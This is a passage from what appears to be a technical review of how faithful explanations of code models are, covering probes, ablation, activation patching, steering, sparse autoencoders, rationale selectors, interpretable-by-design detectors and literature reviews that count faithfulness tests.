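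A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, and updates that list layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and then neurons process the result. Researchers study these activations with several tools:

- Neuron ablation sets the activations of chosen neurons to zero or to their average, to see how the output changes. Researchers can do the same with attention heads or whole layers.
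- Activation patching replaces some activations with those the model produced on a different input.
- Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations to push the output one way. The direction is often the difference between the average activations on two kinds of example.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable thing, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) warns that the dictionary isn't guaranteed to be complete.
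- A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input or output from the activations. It changes nothing in the model.

### What a probe can't show

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. A probe might correctly read from the imaginary detector's activations that `field` has 16 bytes, even though the detector bases its prediction on the function's name.

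Yan and Yao (2026) compared the two directly in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write Python programs, used a static analysis tool to sort them into safe and vulnerable, and built 9,342 pairs covering five types of vulnerability. Probes that read a whole layer distinguished safe programs from vulnerable ones with 71% to 87% accuracy, depending on the type of vulnerability.

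They then took the 256 attention heads with the most accurate probes, set each to zero in turn, and measured how much the model's preference for the safe program over the vulnerable one changed. If probes identified the heads the model uses, ranking the heads by probe accuracy would give roughly the same order as ranking them by this effect. But the correlation between the two rankings was at most 0.072 in absolute value, and the head with the largest effect ranked between 65th and 250th by probe accuracy. Leaving out the model's other 768 heads would weaken any correlation, so the rankings might agree somewhat better across the whole model.

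Steering experiments led to the same conclusion. Yan and Yao added a direction pointing from vulnerable towards safe code, which reduced vulnerable code least when applied at the heads where probes were most accurate. Applying it at the heads whose removal had mattered most reduced vulnerable code more, but also made programs less likely to work. They therefore added a second direction for functional correctness. On tasks prone to cross-site scripting, this cut the share of vulnerable programs from 54.9% to 3.9%, while the share of correct ones fell from 90.2% to 82.3%.

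A probe can also detect vulnerabilities more accurately than the model it was trained on. *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) trained probes to detect vulnerabilities from the activations of three open models. On PrimeVul, a dataset that pairs vulnerable C and C++ functions with harmless versions, the probes were right 58.9% to 60.0% of the time. The models' own yes-or-no answers to the same prompt were 7.4 to 8.7 points less accurate, which is close to guessing. The models may fail to use information in their activations, or the probes may have learned from thousands of labelled functions to combine clues that the models never combine. In either case, highlighting the tokens that most affect the probe's score would explain that score rather than the model's answer.

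*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports a similar gap in code generators, which often write insecure code even when their activations signal the flaw.

### Removing parts of a vulnerability detector

In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) went beyond probing by removing parts of a model while it classified C and C++ functions as vulnerable or safe. They used Gemma-2-2b (2 billion parameters, 26 layers) without further training, and sampled 236 vulnerable and 236 safe functions from PrimeVul. For the ablations, they kept only functions the model had classified correctly, so the starting accuracy was 100% by construction.

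One study replaced the activations of a whole layer with their average over the dataset. In separate tests, it switched off either a single attention head or the 20 neurons in layer 7 that were most active on vulnerable functions compared with safe ones.

| Part removed | Vulnerable functions still flagged | Safe functions still cleared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
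| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| One head in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The fall from 100% to 6% can't show that layer 11 specialises in vulnerabilities. Al Atiiq and colleagues ablated only four of the 26 layers, and removing any one of the four left at most 28% of vulnerable functions flagged. They report no test of whether the model could still do other tasks, such as naming the programming language or saying what a function returns. Without layer 11, the model also wrongly flagged 35% of the safe functions, a higher rate than for the vulnerable ones, which looks more like general disruption than the loss of one skill.

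The percentages in the table are consistent with counts of 83 vulnerable functions and 222 safe ones. If these were all the functions the model had classified correctly, it had identified only about a third of the vulnerable functions but 94% of the safe ones. A model so biased towards "safe" may give that answer after almost any disturbance.

The result for the 20 neurons is more persuasive, because removing only about 0.2% of the layer halved the detection of vulnerable functions and barely affected the safe ones. Al Atiiq and colleagues didn't report removing 20 random neurons for comparison. Removing random neurons would probably change little, so a fairer control would be to remove 20 other neurons that are about equally active. They also don't describe using separate sets of functions to choose the neurons and to test them.

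Even with those controls, the test would show only that the verdict depends on these neurons, not that they represent vulnerabilities. If Gemma had learned to associate long functions with vulnerabilities, neurons that respond to length would be more active on the vulnerable functions, and removing them would also lower detection. In the imaginary detector, neurons that respond to the name `parse_header` would also pass the test.

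*Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (Kumar, Maity and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a random control can matter. The researchers searched ten code models, with up to 14 billion parameters, for the parts responsible for preferring Python to Rust, C# or PHP. They tested each set by copying its activations from a prompt in the other language into a Python prompt, and compared the effect with that of 30 random sets of the same size. In the five base models, the chosen set beat the random ones in only 1 of 15 combinations of model and language when the search could keep at most 12 parts, and in 6 of 15 when it could keep up to 40. The limit on the search can therefore affect whether a behaviour seems to depend on only a few parts of the model.

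In a test for side effects, strong steering towards C# made one model with 14 billion parameters produce more than 120 pieces of C# syntax on control prompts, where it should have produced none.

### Does the model look for safety?

Al Atiiq and colleagues' main claim is that Gemma detects vulnerabilities indirectly, by flagging a function when certain attention heads detect no safe pattern, such as a bounds check. They compared how sharply each head focuses on particular tokens in safe and vulnerable functions. The five heads with the largest differences all focused more sharply in safe functions, and the researchers call them safety detectors.

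The paper's own ablations suggest otherwise. If the model flags code because the safety detectors find nothing, disabling one should make it flag more functions. But disabling the head in layer 0, one of the five detectors, made the model miss 38.5% of the vulnerable functions it had caught, while it still cleared 95.1% of the safe ones. The table has no results for the other four heads, including the top-ranked one. The sharper focus in safe functions could also be an effect of length, because attention tends to spread out over longer text and the vulnerable functions may have been longer.

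Activation patching suggested yet another location. When the researchers inserted the average activations of safe functions into vulnerable ones, the verdict flipped most often at layer 14, in just over 45% of cases. They did not ablate that layer.

The sample also limits the conclusions. It covers nine groups of weaknesses, but one of the categories compared has only nine functions. The claim that detection uses 16% of the model's capacity is based on a trace of a single buffer overflow, in which 1,597 of 9,944 internal features and other nodes were active.

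### Directions for correct and incorrect code

Researchers have also intervened on features from sparse autoencoders. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, had Gemma-2-2b attempt about 1,000 short Python problems from MBPP. A solution counted as correct if it passed all three of the problem's tests, and 29.9% did. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any code, and used existing autoencoders to break them down into features. They discarded features active on more than 2% of a sample of general text.

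They chose features in two ways. To predict whether a solution would be correct, they took the features with the largest t-statistic, which is the difference in average activation between correct and incorrect cases divided by the standard error of that difference. To steer the model towards correct code, they took the feature with the highest separation score:

separation = share of correct cases where the feature is active − share of incorrect cases where it is active

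The highest score was 0.221, so even the best feature for steering was far from a clean switch.

Tahimic and Cheng suggest using the feature chosen to predict errors as an alarm for developers. Its F1 score was 0.821, but flagging every solution would score 0.82 because about 70% of the solutions were wrong. The feature flagged almost every solution. It caught 98.5% of the wrong ones, but only 70.3% of its alarms were right, about the same as flagging solutions at random. The feature chosen to predict correct code scored 0.504, a little better than the 0.46 from always predicting "correct". The gap between the two scores mostly reflects how common errors were, though Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents errors but has no equivalent for correctness.

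Steering towards correct code fixed 4.04% of the wrong solutions and broke 14.66% of the correct ones, or about 28 repaired and 44 broken per 1,000 problems. Tahimic and Cheng propose steering only when the error detector predicts an error, but the detector also flags nearly all the correct solutions, so this would hardly protect them.

They then altered the model's weights so that it could no longer write the steering feature into its activations. This broke 83.6% of the correct solutions, while doing the same for a control feature unrelated to correctness broke 19.0%. The difference is large, but a single control feature is a weak baseline. After the change, the model's programs often shrank to comments or nothing at all. The feature mainly makes spaces, tabs and comments more likely, so the model may need it to write any code, correct or not.

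Removing a feature that was supposed to promote errors corrected only 2.2% of the wrong solutions. Removing the control feature corrected 5.5%, more than steering had. The comparison with steering is rough because the interventions differ, but some of the repairs from steering may come from disturbing the model rather than from anything to do with correctness.

Tahimic and Cheng also measured how steering changed the model's attention to different parts of the prompt. Steering towards correct code raised the share of attention on the test cases by 14.60 percentage points, and steering towards incorrect code lowered it by 12.69. Attention to the problem description fell slightly in both cases. They conclude that successful code generation depends on the test cases rather than the description, and that prompts should put examples first.

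The experiment is weak support for that advice, though the advice may be sound. Steering towards correct code broke more solutions than it fixed, so the extra attention to the test cases did not generally come with better code. The model repeated the digit 8 when steered towards incorrect code, so the loss of attention in that case is little evidence about ordinary mistakes. A more direct test would be to delete the test cases from some prompts and the description from others, then count how many solutions still pass.

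### Finding bugs in Java

Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, used sparse autoencoders without intervening on the models. They ran buggy Java functions and their repaired versions through GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, and kept the features whose activation differed most between the two versions. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on these features to tell buggy functions from repaired ones.

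| Dataset | Bugs | Best F1 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java | 90 | 0.89 | Gemma 2B |
| Defects4J | 488 | 0.76 | GPT-2 Small |
| HumanEval (Java, with inserted bugs) | 162 | 0.67 | Gemma 2B |

Half the functions in each dataset are buggy, so always answering "buggy" would score 0.67, the same as the best result on HumanEval. The 0.89 on GitBug-Java is much higher, but a fifth of that dataset is only about 36 functions, and the researchers trained classifiers on every layer with different numbers of features. If 0.89 is the best of those results, some of it is probably luck. The result on Defects4J, the largest dataset, is more reliable.

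This is the same kind of evidence that a probe gives. The random forest made the decision, and neither language model was asked to find a bug. Listing the features that the forest relied on could faithfully explain the forest, but not how GPT-2 or Gemma would judge the code. Melo and colleagues warn that the features may reflect superficial patterns in the input. They cite work showing that sparse autoencoders find features that look equally interpretable in transformers with random weights, which haven't learned anything.

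### Checking an explanation from the inside

An internal intervention could test an attribution by following information after it leaves its original token. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) did this for misleading names and comments. They wrote 45 short Python functions whose names and comments matched the code, then changed either the text or the code so that the two disagreed. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters then predicted each function's output. The disagreement lowered their accuracy by 39.7 percentage points on average, and many of the wrong answers were what the misleading name or comment suggested.

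The researchers changed the word "even" to "odd" in one function and left the code the same. They then patched activations from one version into the other, one token and one layer at a time. In early layers, the answer changed most when they patched the altered word, and in the last layers when they patched the final token of the prompt. Both results are nearly inevitable, because the word is the only thing that differs at first and the model produces its answer from the final token. In the middle layers, the answer changed when they patched the `0` in the code's test for even numbers, because that token's activations contained information from the misleading word.

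This matters for attributions based on attention. If a tool used attention from the middle layers and highlighted the `0`, a programmer would assume the model had checked the arithmetic, although the token was partly carrying information from the word "odd". Patching could expose that mistake. Abdelsalam and colleagues didn't compare their results with an attribution method, but their 45 functions would suit such a comparison well.

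He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closer to an internal explanation in *CodeCircuit*. For each line of code that a small Gemma model writes, they draw a graph linking the input tokens to the model's internal features and then to its output. They use the graph's shape to predict whether the line is correct, with GPT-4o's labels as the ground truth, and report that changing some features can repair faulty code. But a graph's shape could predict errors even if its links misrepresented what the line depended on. An ablation test with a random baseline could check the links.

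A written reason is harder to test because the researcher first has to find what it refers to inside the model. Suppose a detector's explanation for flagging `parse_header` is that the copy is unchecked. The researcher could use other programs to find a direction in the model's activations that separates checked copies from unchecked ones, and confirm that the model can't distinguish the two without that direction. She then removes the direction while the model judges `parse_header`. If the verdict changes, and removing random directions of similar size does not change it, the reason gains support. If the verdict stays the same, the reason becomes doubtful, although the model might also hold the information in a form the researcher missed.

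No published study seems to use an internal intervention to check a particular attribution or written reason for a code model. Jia and colleagues' test, which blocks a model's access to its own reasoning, comes close, but they applied it to answers influenced by hints rather than to verdicts about code.

All of these methods need access to the model's activations, and some change its weights, so people who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't use them. Training sparse autoencoders also takes a lot of compute, which encourages researchers to study the few small models that already have public ones. Lbath and Amini's probes were applied to models of around 30 billion parameters and larger, but the interventions described here were tested only on models of up to 14 billion, and both the vulnerability circuit and the correctness features come from a model with 2 billion. That model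 failed about 70% of short Python problems and probably missed most of the vulnerable functions it was given. A more capable detector may rely on quite different features of the code.

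## Building models whose explanations are faithful by design

Most of the explanations discussed so far describe models that were not trained to produce explanations. Another approach is to make the explanation part of the computation, so that the model has to use it to reach an output. For example, a detector might classify a function using only three selected lines or a written description of what the code does. The explanation may still be unfaithful if the design lets the model reach its output without relying on it.

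### Selecting code first and classifying it second

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced the simplest version in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), for texts such as beer reviews. One network, the selector, reads the whole input and picks a rationale. A second network, the predictor, receives only the rationale and outputs the label. If zₜ is 1 when the selector keeps token t and 0 when it drops it, the two networks train together to minimise

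loss = prediction error from the kept tokens + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The second term keeps the rationale short. The third penalises every switch between kept and dropped tokens, which favours whole phrases over scattered words.

The predictor receives only the rationale, so it can't rely on anything else. It was also trained on rationales, so these fragments are in-distribution for it, unlike the fragments in an ordinary sufficiency test.

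But the selector has access to the whole input, so it can classify the code itself and signal the result through the tokens it keeps. Suppose it learns that functions called `parse_header` are usually vulnerable. It could keep one semicolon whenever that name appears and one closing brace otherwise, and the predictor would learn that a semicolon means "vulnerable". Training rewards this because the predictions would be as accurate as the name allows and the rationale as short as possible. The predictor does rely on the semicolon, but the rationale doesn't show that the selector based its decision on the function's name. Yu and colleagues described this failure in text classifiers in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019).

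A semicolon at least looks wrong to a reader. The selector could instead keep line 4 when it detects the name and line 3 when it doesn't. The choice of line would still encode the label, but a programmer would find the highlighted unchecked copy convincing.

Yu and colleagues' remedy is to add a third network that learns to predict the label from the dropped tokens, while the selector learns to make it fail. If the selector kept only a semicolon, the name and the copy would both be among the dropped tokens, so the third network would succeed and the selector would have to keep more tokens. In a function with two separate overflows, the selector would have to mark both.

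The evidence for this failure comes from text tasks. In *Information-theoretic Source Code Vulnerability Highlighting* (2021), Nguyen and colleagues trained a similar selector on C code and compared its choices with the statements known to be vulnerable, which tests whether the choices are correct. No study seems to have tested such a selector on code for hidden labels, although this is fairly easy to do with code. A researcher could rename the function when its name is outside the rationale, then run both networks again. If the verdict changes, the selector must have used the name.

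### Detectors that read explanations

In VulnLens, by Trad and colleagues, the explanations are seven descriptions of each function, written by GPT-5.4 rather than chosen by a selector and given to the detector as input. GPT-5.4 isn't trained together with the detector, so it isn't rewarded for encoding information in a way that only the detector can use. But the detector also receives the source code, so it can reach a verdict without relying on the descriptions.

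A frozen language model with about 7 billion parameters first turns the code and each description into numerical representations. The code representation then passes through seven attention steps, one per description, and each step mixes in information from that description. Finally, the detector averages the result over the tokens and adds the average of the original code representation:

summary = average(code after reading the descriptions) + average(original code)

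A linear classifier makes the prediction from this sum. The second term keeps the code available when the descriptions add little, but it also means the detector could learn to ignore the descriptions.

Trad and colleagues checked whether it does, using 526 test functions, about half of them vulnerable. The numbers are percentages, averaged over five training runs.

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
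|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VulnLens | 75.5 | 72.8 | 82.3 | 77.2 |
| Trained on code only | 67.9 | 66.4 | 73.7 | 69.9 |
| Descriptions removed at test time | 71.3 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 67.1 |
| Descriptions shuffled during training | 62.0 | 59.8 | 75.6 | 66.8 |

The comparison with the code-only detector shows that the descriptions are useful. In the third row, the researchers trained the full detector and then withheld the descriptions, which lowered F1 by 10.1 points. They call this a test of whether the detector relies on the descriptions, not a measure of how much the descriptions add, because the detector never trained without them. Some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input, as in any ablation test.

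Without descriptions, the detector flagged about 37% of the functions instead of 57%. It missed many more vulnerabilities but also raised fewer false alarms, and its accuracy was still higher than the code-only detector's. So part of the fall in F1 comes from the detector flagging fewer functions overall. Flagging every function would give an F1 of 67.2. The detector responds to the descriptions, but this test can't show that it uses the information they give about a particular function.

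One experiment suggests that errors in the descriptions may not matter much to detection. The researchers used a smaller DeepSeek model instead of GPT-5.4 to write the descriptions and retrained the detector. Reviewers had rated only 58% and 66% of the smaller model's descriptions fully correct, compared with at least 97.6% of GPT-5.4's, yet F1 fell by less than a point, to 76.4%. Trad and colleagues suggest that the detector may learn to ignore unsupported details. That would help detection, but someone who finds a false statement in a description couldn't tell whether it affected the verdict.

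A more precise test would change one statement. In an example from the virtual machine software QEMU, a function reads an array at a position that it never checks. GPT-5.4 classified this function as safe when given only the code, but it wrote in its description of memory use that no visible check limits the position, and VulnLens flagged the function. A researcher could rewrite that sentence to say that a check exists, leave the other six descriptions unchanged, and see whether the verdict changes. As a control, she could reword the sentence without changing its meaning.

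Even if the verdict did depend on the description, the whole pipeline would be faithful only if the description also depended on the code it cites. The audit found that GPT-5.4's statements are nearly always true, but didn't test what led it to make them. GPT-5.4 also receives the project and file names, so for a well-known vulnerable function it might emphasise the missing check because the bug appeared in its training data. Adding the check to the code and generating a new description would show whether the description follows the code.

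### Chains that a program can check

*Detecting Interprocedural Software Vulnerabilities Using Causal Deep Learning* (Shuvo, 2026), a master's thesis at Bishop's University, presents a detector that explains each alert with a path through the program, from where untrusted data enters to a dangerous operation, called a sink. In one example, a program reads text with `fgets` in one file, trims it, passes it to a function in another file, and runs it as a shell command with `system`.

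The detector represents a program as a graph that includes links between functions. A graph neural network scores the nodes and edges, and a search builds a path of at most five steps from the most promising starting points. At each step, the search checks that execution can get from one node to the next, that the data or a condition connects them, that calls and returns match, and that pointers could refer to the same memory. This makes the path checkable against the code, much like the reasoning graphs in DAGVUL and the records in VERA. On the test set, 82.3% of the returned paths passed all the checks.

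The thesis calls the chains causally faithful, but defines this as faithfulness to the program's control and data flow, which is closer to correctness. The design doesn't ensure that the verdict depends on the chain. The network computes its verdict by pooling information from all the nodes in the graph, and the search for a chain is separate, so the verdict would be the same if the search returned a different chain or none.

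Shuvo therefore tested the link by editing the graph in three ways and rerunning the detector. One edit strengthens a check that guards the sink, another removes the edge that carries untrusted data into a called function, and the third replaces the sink with something harmless. The main measure is the squared change in predicted probability, averaged over graphs. The third column gives its square root to show the rough size of the change.

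| Edit | Mean squared change | Square root | Changed in the expected direction | No valid chain left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the check | 0.0041 | 0.06 | 81% | 53% |
| Cut the call link | 0.0098 | 0.10 | 83% | 60% |
| Replace the sink | 0.129 | 0.36 | 94% | 93% |

Shuvo concludes that the model relies heavily on its chains. Replacing the sink has a large effect, which suggests that the verdict depends on dangerous operations. But a good detector should react to that edit whatever path the explanation showed, because the edit removes the vulnerability. If untrusted data could reach the same `system` call by two routes, and the chain showed the one the detector had not used, the test would still appear to succeed.

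Cutting the call link tests the path itself more directly, but the result is weak. If the verdict depended on untrusted data flowing along the chain, cutting the link should change the probability about as much as removing the sink does. The cut left no valid chain in 60% of cases, yet the probability typically moved by 0.10 or less. The thesis treats such small changes as a sign of stability, but they could equally mean that the verdict depends little on how the data reaches the sink.

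The thesis also reports that 49% of the attribution falls on nodes in the chain, a striking share given that a chain has five or six nodes and the average test graph has about 1,360. However, the search tends to select nodes that the network scores highly, so some of this overlap results from the method itself. The measure also depends on the accuracy of the attributions.

These figures need to be reproduced before anyone relies on them. A table of "prototype" results from 256 test graphs reports a mean squared change of about 8 × 10⁻⁹, with 2.3% of the attribution on the chain. The thesis presents this table as an illustration of different stages of training, but the change is roughly 500,000 times smaller than the smallest one above. Training may account for some of the difference, because the loss includes a term that favors lower confidence after small edits. This could make the model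 depend more on the right code, but it also trains the model for this particular test. Making the same kinds of edits away from the chain would be a useful control.

A stricter design would compute the verdict from the chain alone and label a function safe if no chain scored high enough. This is a form of select-then-predict in which the selector can choose only valid program paths. The selector couldn't encode the label by picking a lone semicolon, but it might still encode it by choosing one valid path over another.

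### Predicting the vulnerable lines directly

A model can also learn to output the vulnerable lines directly, without an attribution method. In *LocVul*, Kalouptsoglou, Siavvas and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT to classify functions and CodeT5 to write out the vulnerable lines of any function that CodeBERT flags. They trained CodeT5 on vulnerable functions from BigVul paired with their reference lines. CodeT5 sometimes writes a line that isn't in the function, such as `copyString(buffer, input);` instead of `strcpy(buffer, input);`, and LocVul then replaces it with the most similar line from the function.

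For about 60% of the vulnerable functions, LocVul returned exactly the reference lines. It placed at least one reference line in the top ten for 82.8% of functions, compared with 71.4% when the researchers ranked lines by CodeBERT's attention. It also put a correct line higher in the list. The advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers measured how much code a reviewer would have to read across the whole test set. Finding 20% of the vulnerable lines meant reading 0.57% of the code with LocVul and 0.61% with attention.

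Kalouptsoglou and colleagues count it as an advantage that the line model doesn't inherit spurious patterns from the classifier. This helps with finding bugs, but it is a problem for explaining the classifier, because the line model has no access to how the classifier made its prediction. If the classifier flagged `parse_header` because of its name, the line model could still return line 4. The line model was also trained only on vulnerable functions, so it may well return a line even when the alert is false.

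A vulnerability detector could be built to flag a function only if it marks at least one of the function's lines. If it marked line 4, an unsafe copy, the function would then be flagged because of that line. But the model reads the whole function before marking line 4, so it might mark the copy when the function is called `parse_header` and not when it is called `show_title`. The marked line is therefore another output that needs explaining as much as the function's label did. Renaming the function or repairing the copy would test what the marking depends on.

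### Training a model so that attributions work

Researchers can also keep ordinary attributions but train the model so that they are reliable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, take this approach with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters built by the company Guide Labs. They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions:

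- Agreement: the attribution predicts how the output will change when someone intervenes, to within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: the intervention produces a kind of input or internal state that the model's training covered.

Agreement requires |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where Δ is the observed change in the model's raw score for an output, Δ̂ is the change the attribution predicts, and ξ is the tolerance. The definition applies only to a stated set of interventions, so an attribution can be faithful for one set but not another.

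The running example shows why the set matters. Suppose a detector needs both the array size on line 3 and the copy on line 4 to recognise the overflow. Masking either one lowers its score by 2.0, so each gets an attribution of 2.0. These attributions automatically match the effect of masking one token, because they are defined as that effect. Adding them predicts that masking both tokens will lower the score by 4.0, but the actual fall is probably still about 2.0, because masking one is already enough to stop the detector from recognising the overflow.

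Validity addresses the problem that ordinary ablation tests give a model inputs unlike those it was trained on. Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked tokens, so a mask is a normal input for it. However, in the standard form of this training, each token has the same independent chance of being hidden. An explanation is more likely to hide a whole statement and leave everything around it visible, and the model may have seen few examples of that.

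Developers of a vulnerability detector could apply this idea fairly easily by masking random statements during fine-tuning and deploying the resulting model. The tested model and the deployed model would then be the same, unlike with ROAR and F-Fidelity.

Madsen and colleagues also want the model to explain its outputs in terms of human concepts. Just before the output, Steerling-8B has a layer that represents concepts from a library of over 33,000, each with a name and a description. The score for an output y is then a sum:

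score(y) = Σ over concepts c of φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the residual, the part of the score that the concepts don't account for. Because the last step is a sum, removing a concept's contribution changes the score by exactly φ_c(y), so the agreement needs no tolerance.

An exact sum can still mislead if the residual supplies most of the score, because the concepts then explain very little. A concept can also carry information that its name doesn't mention, which the researchers call leakage. In a detector, a concept named "unchecked copy" might also respond to the function name `parse_header`. Removing the concept could lower the score by exactly the 2.1 that the explanation attributes to it, but the reader would still be wrong about why the function was flagged. Madsen and colleagues use extra training losses to discourage both problems. They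 also require that the description of each concept be accurate and that the concepts account for a stated share of the prediction. Leakage would be easy to look for in code by renaming the function and checking whether "unchecked copy" becomes less active.

The sum also covers only the final step, not how the model got from the tokens to the concepts, and the researchers don't claim to have made the whole model understandable. For a vulnerability detector, someone would have to label training code with suitable concepts, and labels taken from fixing commits would introduce their own errors.

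According to the company's own paper, Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The concept layer accounts for 4% of its parameters. If independent tests confirm these results, the loss in performance would be modest for many uses, which would weaken the common objection that designs like this make models worse.

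### Programs that come with justifications

Code generators could also be designed to explain the programs they write. *Intelligent Coding Systems Should Write Programs with Justifications* (2025) argues that these systems should give users, especially those who can't read the code, a clear justification for each program. The justification should fit how users think about the task and match what the program does. The paper suggests combining neural networks with formal rules that would guide the model during training and let a tool check each justification against the program.

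This is a position paper, so the system has not been built yet. The checks it proposes would mainly establish that a justification is correct. For `last(items)`, a tool could confirm that the function returns the final item and raises an error when the list is empty. It couldn't determine from the program alone whether the model used a negative index because of an instruction in the prompt or because most Python programmers write it that way.

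To make the justification faithful as well, the system could write it first and then generate the program from the justification alone, without the original prompt. Changing "final item" to "first item" in the justification should then change the program. But the first stage could put the finished code in the justification for the second stage to copy, much as the models that Jia and colleagues trained drafted their lookup tables in their reasoning. The program would then depend entirely on its justification, but the user would still not know why the model wrote the code that way.

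## How often faithfulness is checked, and why so seldom

Researchers have been able to test explanations of code models by ablation since at least 2019, but two literature reviews suggest that they rarely do. One review found no such tests in 59 studies, though its sample leaves out many of the studies that ran them.

### Zero out of 59

Le and Le's *From Black-Box to Glass-Box* is a mapping study, a review that sorts papers on a topic into categories and counts them. In January 2026 they searched IEEE Xplore, Scopus and ScienceDirect for peer-reviewed work since 2019 on explainable AI in software engineering. The search returned 126 records. Removing duplicates left 106, screening titles and abstracts left 76, and reading the full texts left 59.

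Each of the 59 studies was rated on whether anyone had validated the faithfulness of the explanations. None was rated "yes", 16 were rated "partial" and 43 were rated "no". Code generators and vulnerability detectors are in the second row of the table.

| Phase of software development | Studies | Partly validated | Not validated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and design | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Implementation and security | 23 | 6 | 17 |
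| Testing and debugging | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| Maintenance and operations | 13 | 3 | 10 |

Only 4 of the 37 studies of language models (11%) reached "partial", compared with 12 of the 22 studies of other models (55%). The four cover a vulnerability detector explained with SHAP, a classifier of software requirements, and two tools that retrieve reference material before they review or write code.

Le and Le suggest that the problem lies in pairing language models with prose explanations. Their coding table fits this, since 3 of the 32 studies with prose explanations reached "partial", compared with 11 of the 23 with attributions. But only six language-model studies used attributions, and one of them reached "partial". Six studies are too few to tell whether the type of model or the form of explanation matters more.

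### What "partial" means

The coding rule required causal validation for a "yes" and apparently validation by some proxy for a "partial". Le and Le don't say whether an ablation test counts as causal validation or as a proxy. It could be causal, because the researcher changes the input and observes the effect. It could also be a proxy, because nobody observes the model's reasoning directly, but then hardly any study could earn a "yes".

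The "partial" category seems loose, judging by EvaluateXAI, one of its 16 studies. According to the larger of the two reviews, EvaluateXAI ran the same explainer 100 times on each of 500 inputs and measured how much the rankings changed. This tests whether an explainer is stable, but a stable explainer can still be unfaithful.

The coders agreed well on the fifth of the sample used to check agreement, about 12 studies, with a kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This shows that they applied the rule in much the same way, but not that the rule identifies tests of faithfulness.

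The sample is also strange. At least five of the 59 papers are surveys, which usually have no explanations of their own to validate. All five count as language-model studies without validation, but leaving them out would only raise the share with validation from 4 of 37 to 4 of 32. Other papers in the sample are about fact-checking, questions about financial tables, and monitoring oil wells.

The missing studies matter more. The 59 studies include neither of the ablation studies by Warnecke and Ganz, nor *Beyond Fidelity*, CFExplainer, SIVAND or WheaCha. In all of these, researchers ran a model on altered code to find out what its predictions depended on. Their absence is probably due more to the search terms than to the choice of databases, because Scopus covers many of the venues that publish such work. The search combined explainability with phrases such as "code generation" and "large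 language model", or with general terms for the software life cycle, but did not include vulnerability detection, faithfulness or fidelity.

The figure of zero out of 59 therefore applies only to this sample, not to the whole field. It is still a little informative, because someone who searches for explainable AI and code generation will find mostly papers like these.

### A larger review

The 2025 journal version of *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for ML/DL-based Software Engineering*, by Cao, Sun and colleagues, selected 108 studies from 2012 to 2024 out of more than 92,000 search results. It includes *Beyond Fidelity*, CFExplainer, SIVAND and WheaCha, but still omits the studies by Warnecke and Ganz, probably because it covers software engineering and AI venues rather than security ones. Only two studies seem to appear in both this review and Le and Le's, partly because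 most of Le and Le's sample dates from 2025 or later.

Of the 108 studies, 34 evaluated their explanations only with anecdotes or user studies, 26 only with numerical measures, and 17 with both. For the other 31, the review lists no evaluation. The 43 studies that used numerical measures had more than 30 different metrics between them.

Cao and colleagues sort the metrics by the property they measure. They call faithfulness to the model "correctness". They use "coherence" for agreement with what people already know or believe, which covers both plausibility and the truth of what an explanation says about the code.

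| Property, as the review names it | What it measures | Studies listed |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | agreement with prior knowledge, such as reference lines or expert answers | 20 |
| Correctness | faithfulness to the model | 8 |
| Compactness | the size of the explanation | 5 |
| Consistency | whether repeated runs give the same explanation | 3 |
| Continuity | whether similar inputs get similar explanations | 2 |
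| Contrastivity | whether different outputs get different explanations | 2 |

These counts are minimums because the review lists only metrics that at least two studies used. The row for correctness omits *Beyond Fidelity* and one other study that the review's text describes as measuring fidelity. It also omits Chu and colleagues, who checked how often removing the edges in an explanation changed the prediction. However, one of the eight studies in the row is there only because it compared the rankings of different explainers, and explainers can agree with each other and all be wrong about the model. After these corrections, roughly one study in ten measured faithfulness.

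The pattern is similar for vulnerability detection. Nine of the 14 studies appear under coherence and one under correctness. Adding *Beyond Fidelity* and Chu and colleagues raises the correctness count to three. Of the seven studies on program synthesis, one appears under coherence and one under correctness.

Neither review asked researchers why they had not tested faithfulness, so the reasons have to be inferred from what researchers did and from remarks they made in passing. Some of these reasons have much better support than others.

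### No answer key, and easy substitutes

No dataset records what a detector relied on when it flagged a function. Cao and colleagues attribute the lack of standard metrics to this missing ground truth, which seems right. But ablation tests of faithfulness don't need ground truth, so its absence doesn't explain why so many studies skip them.

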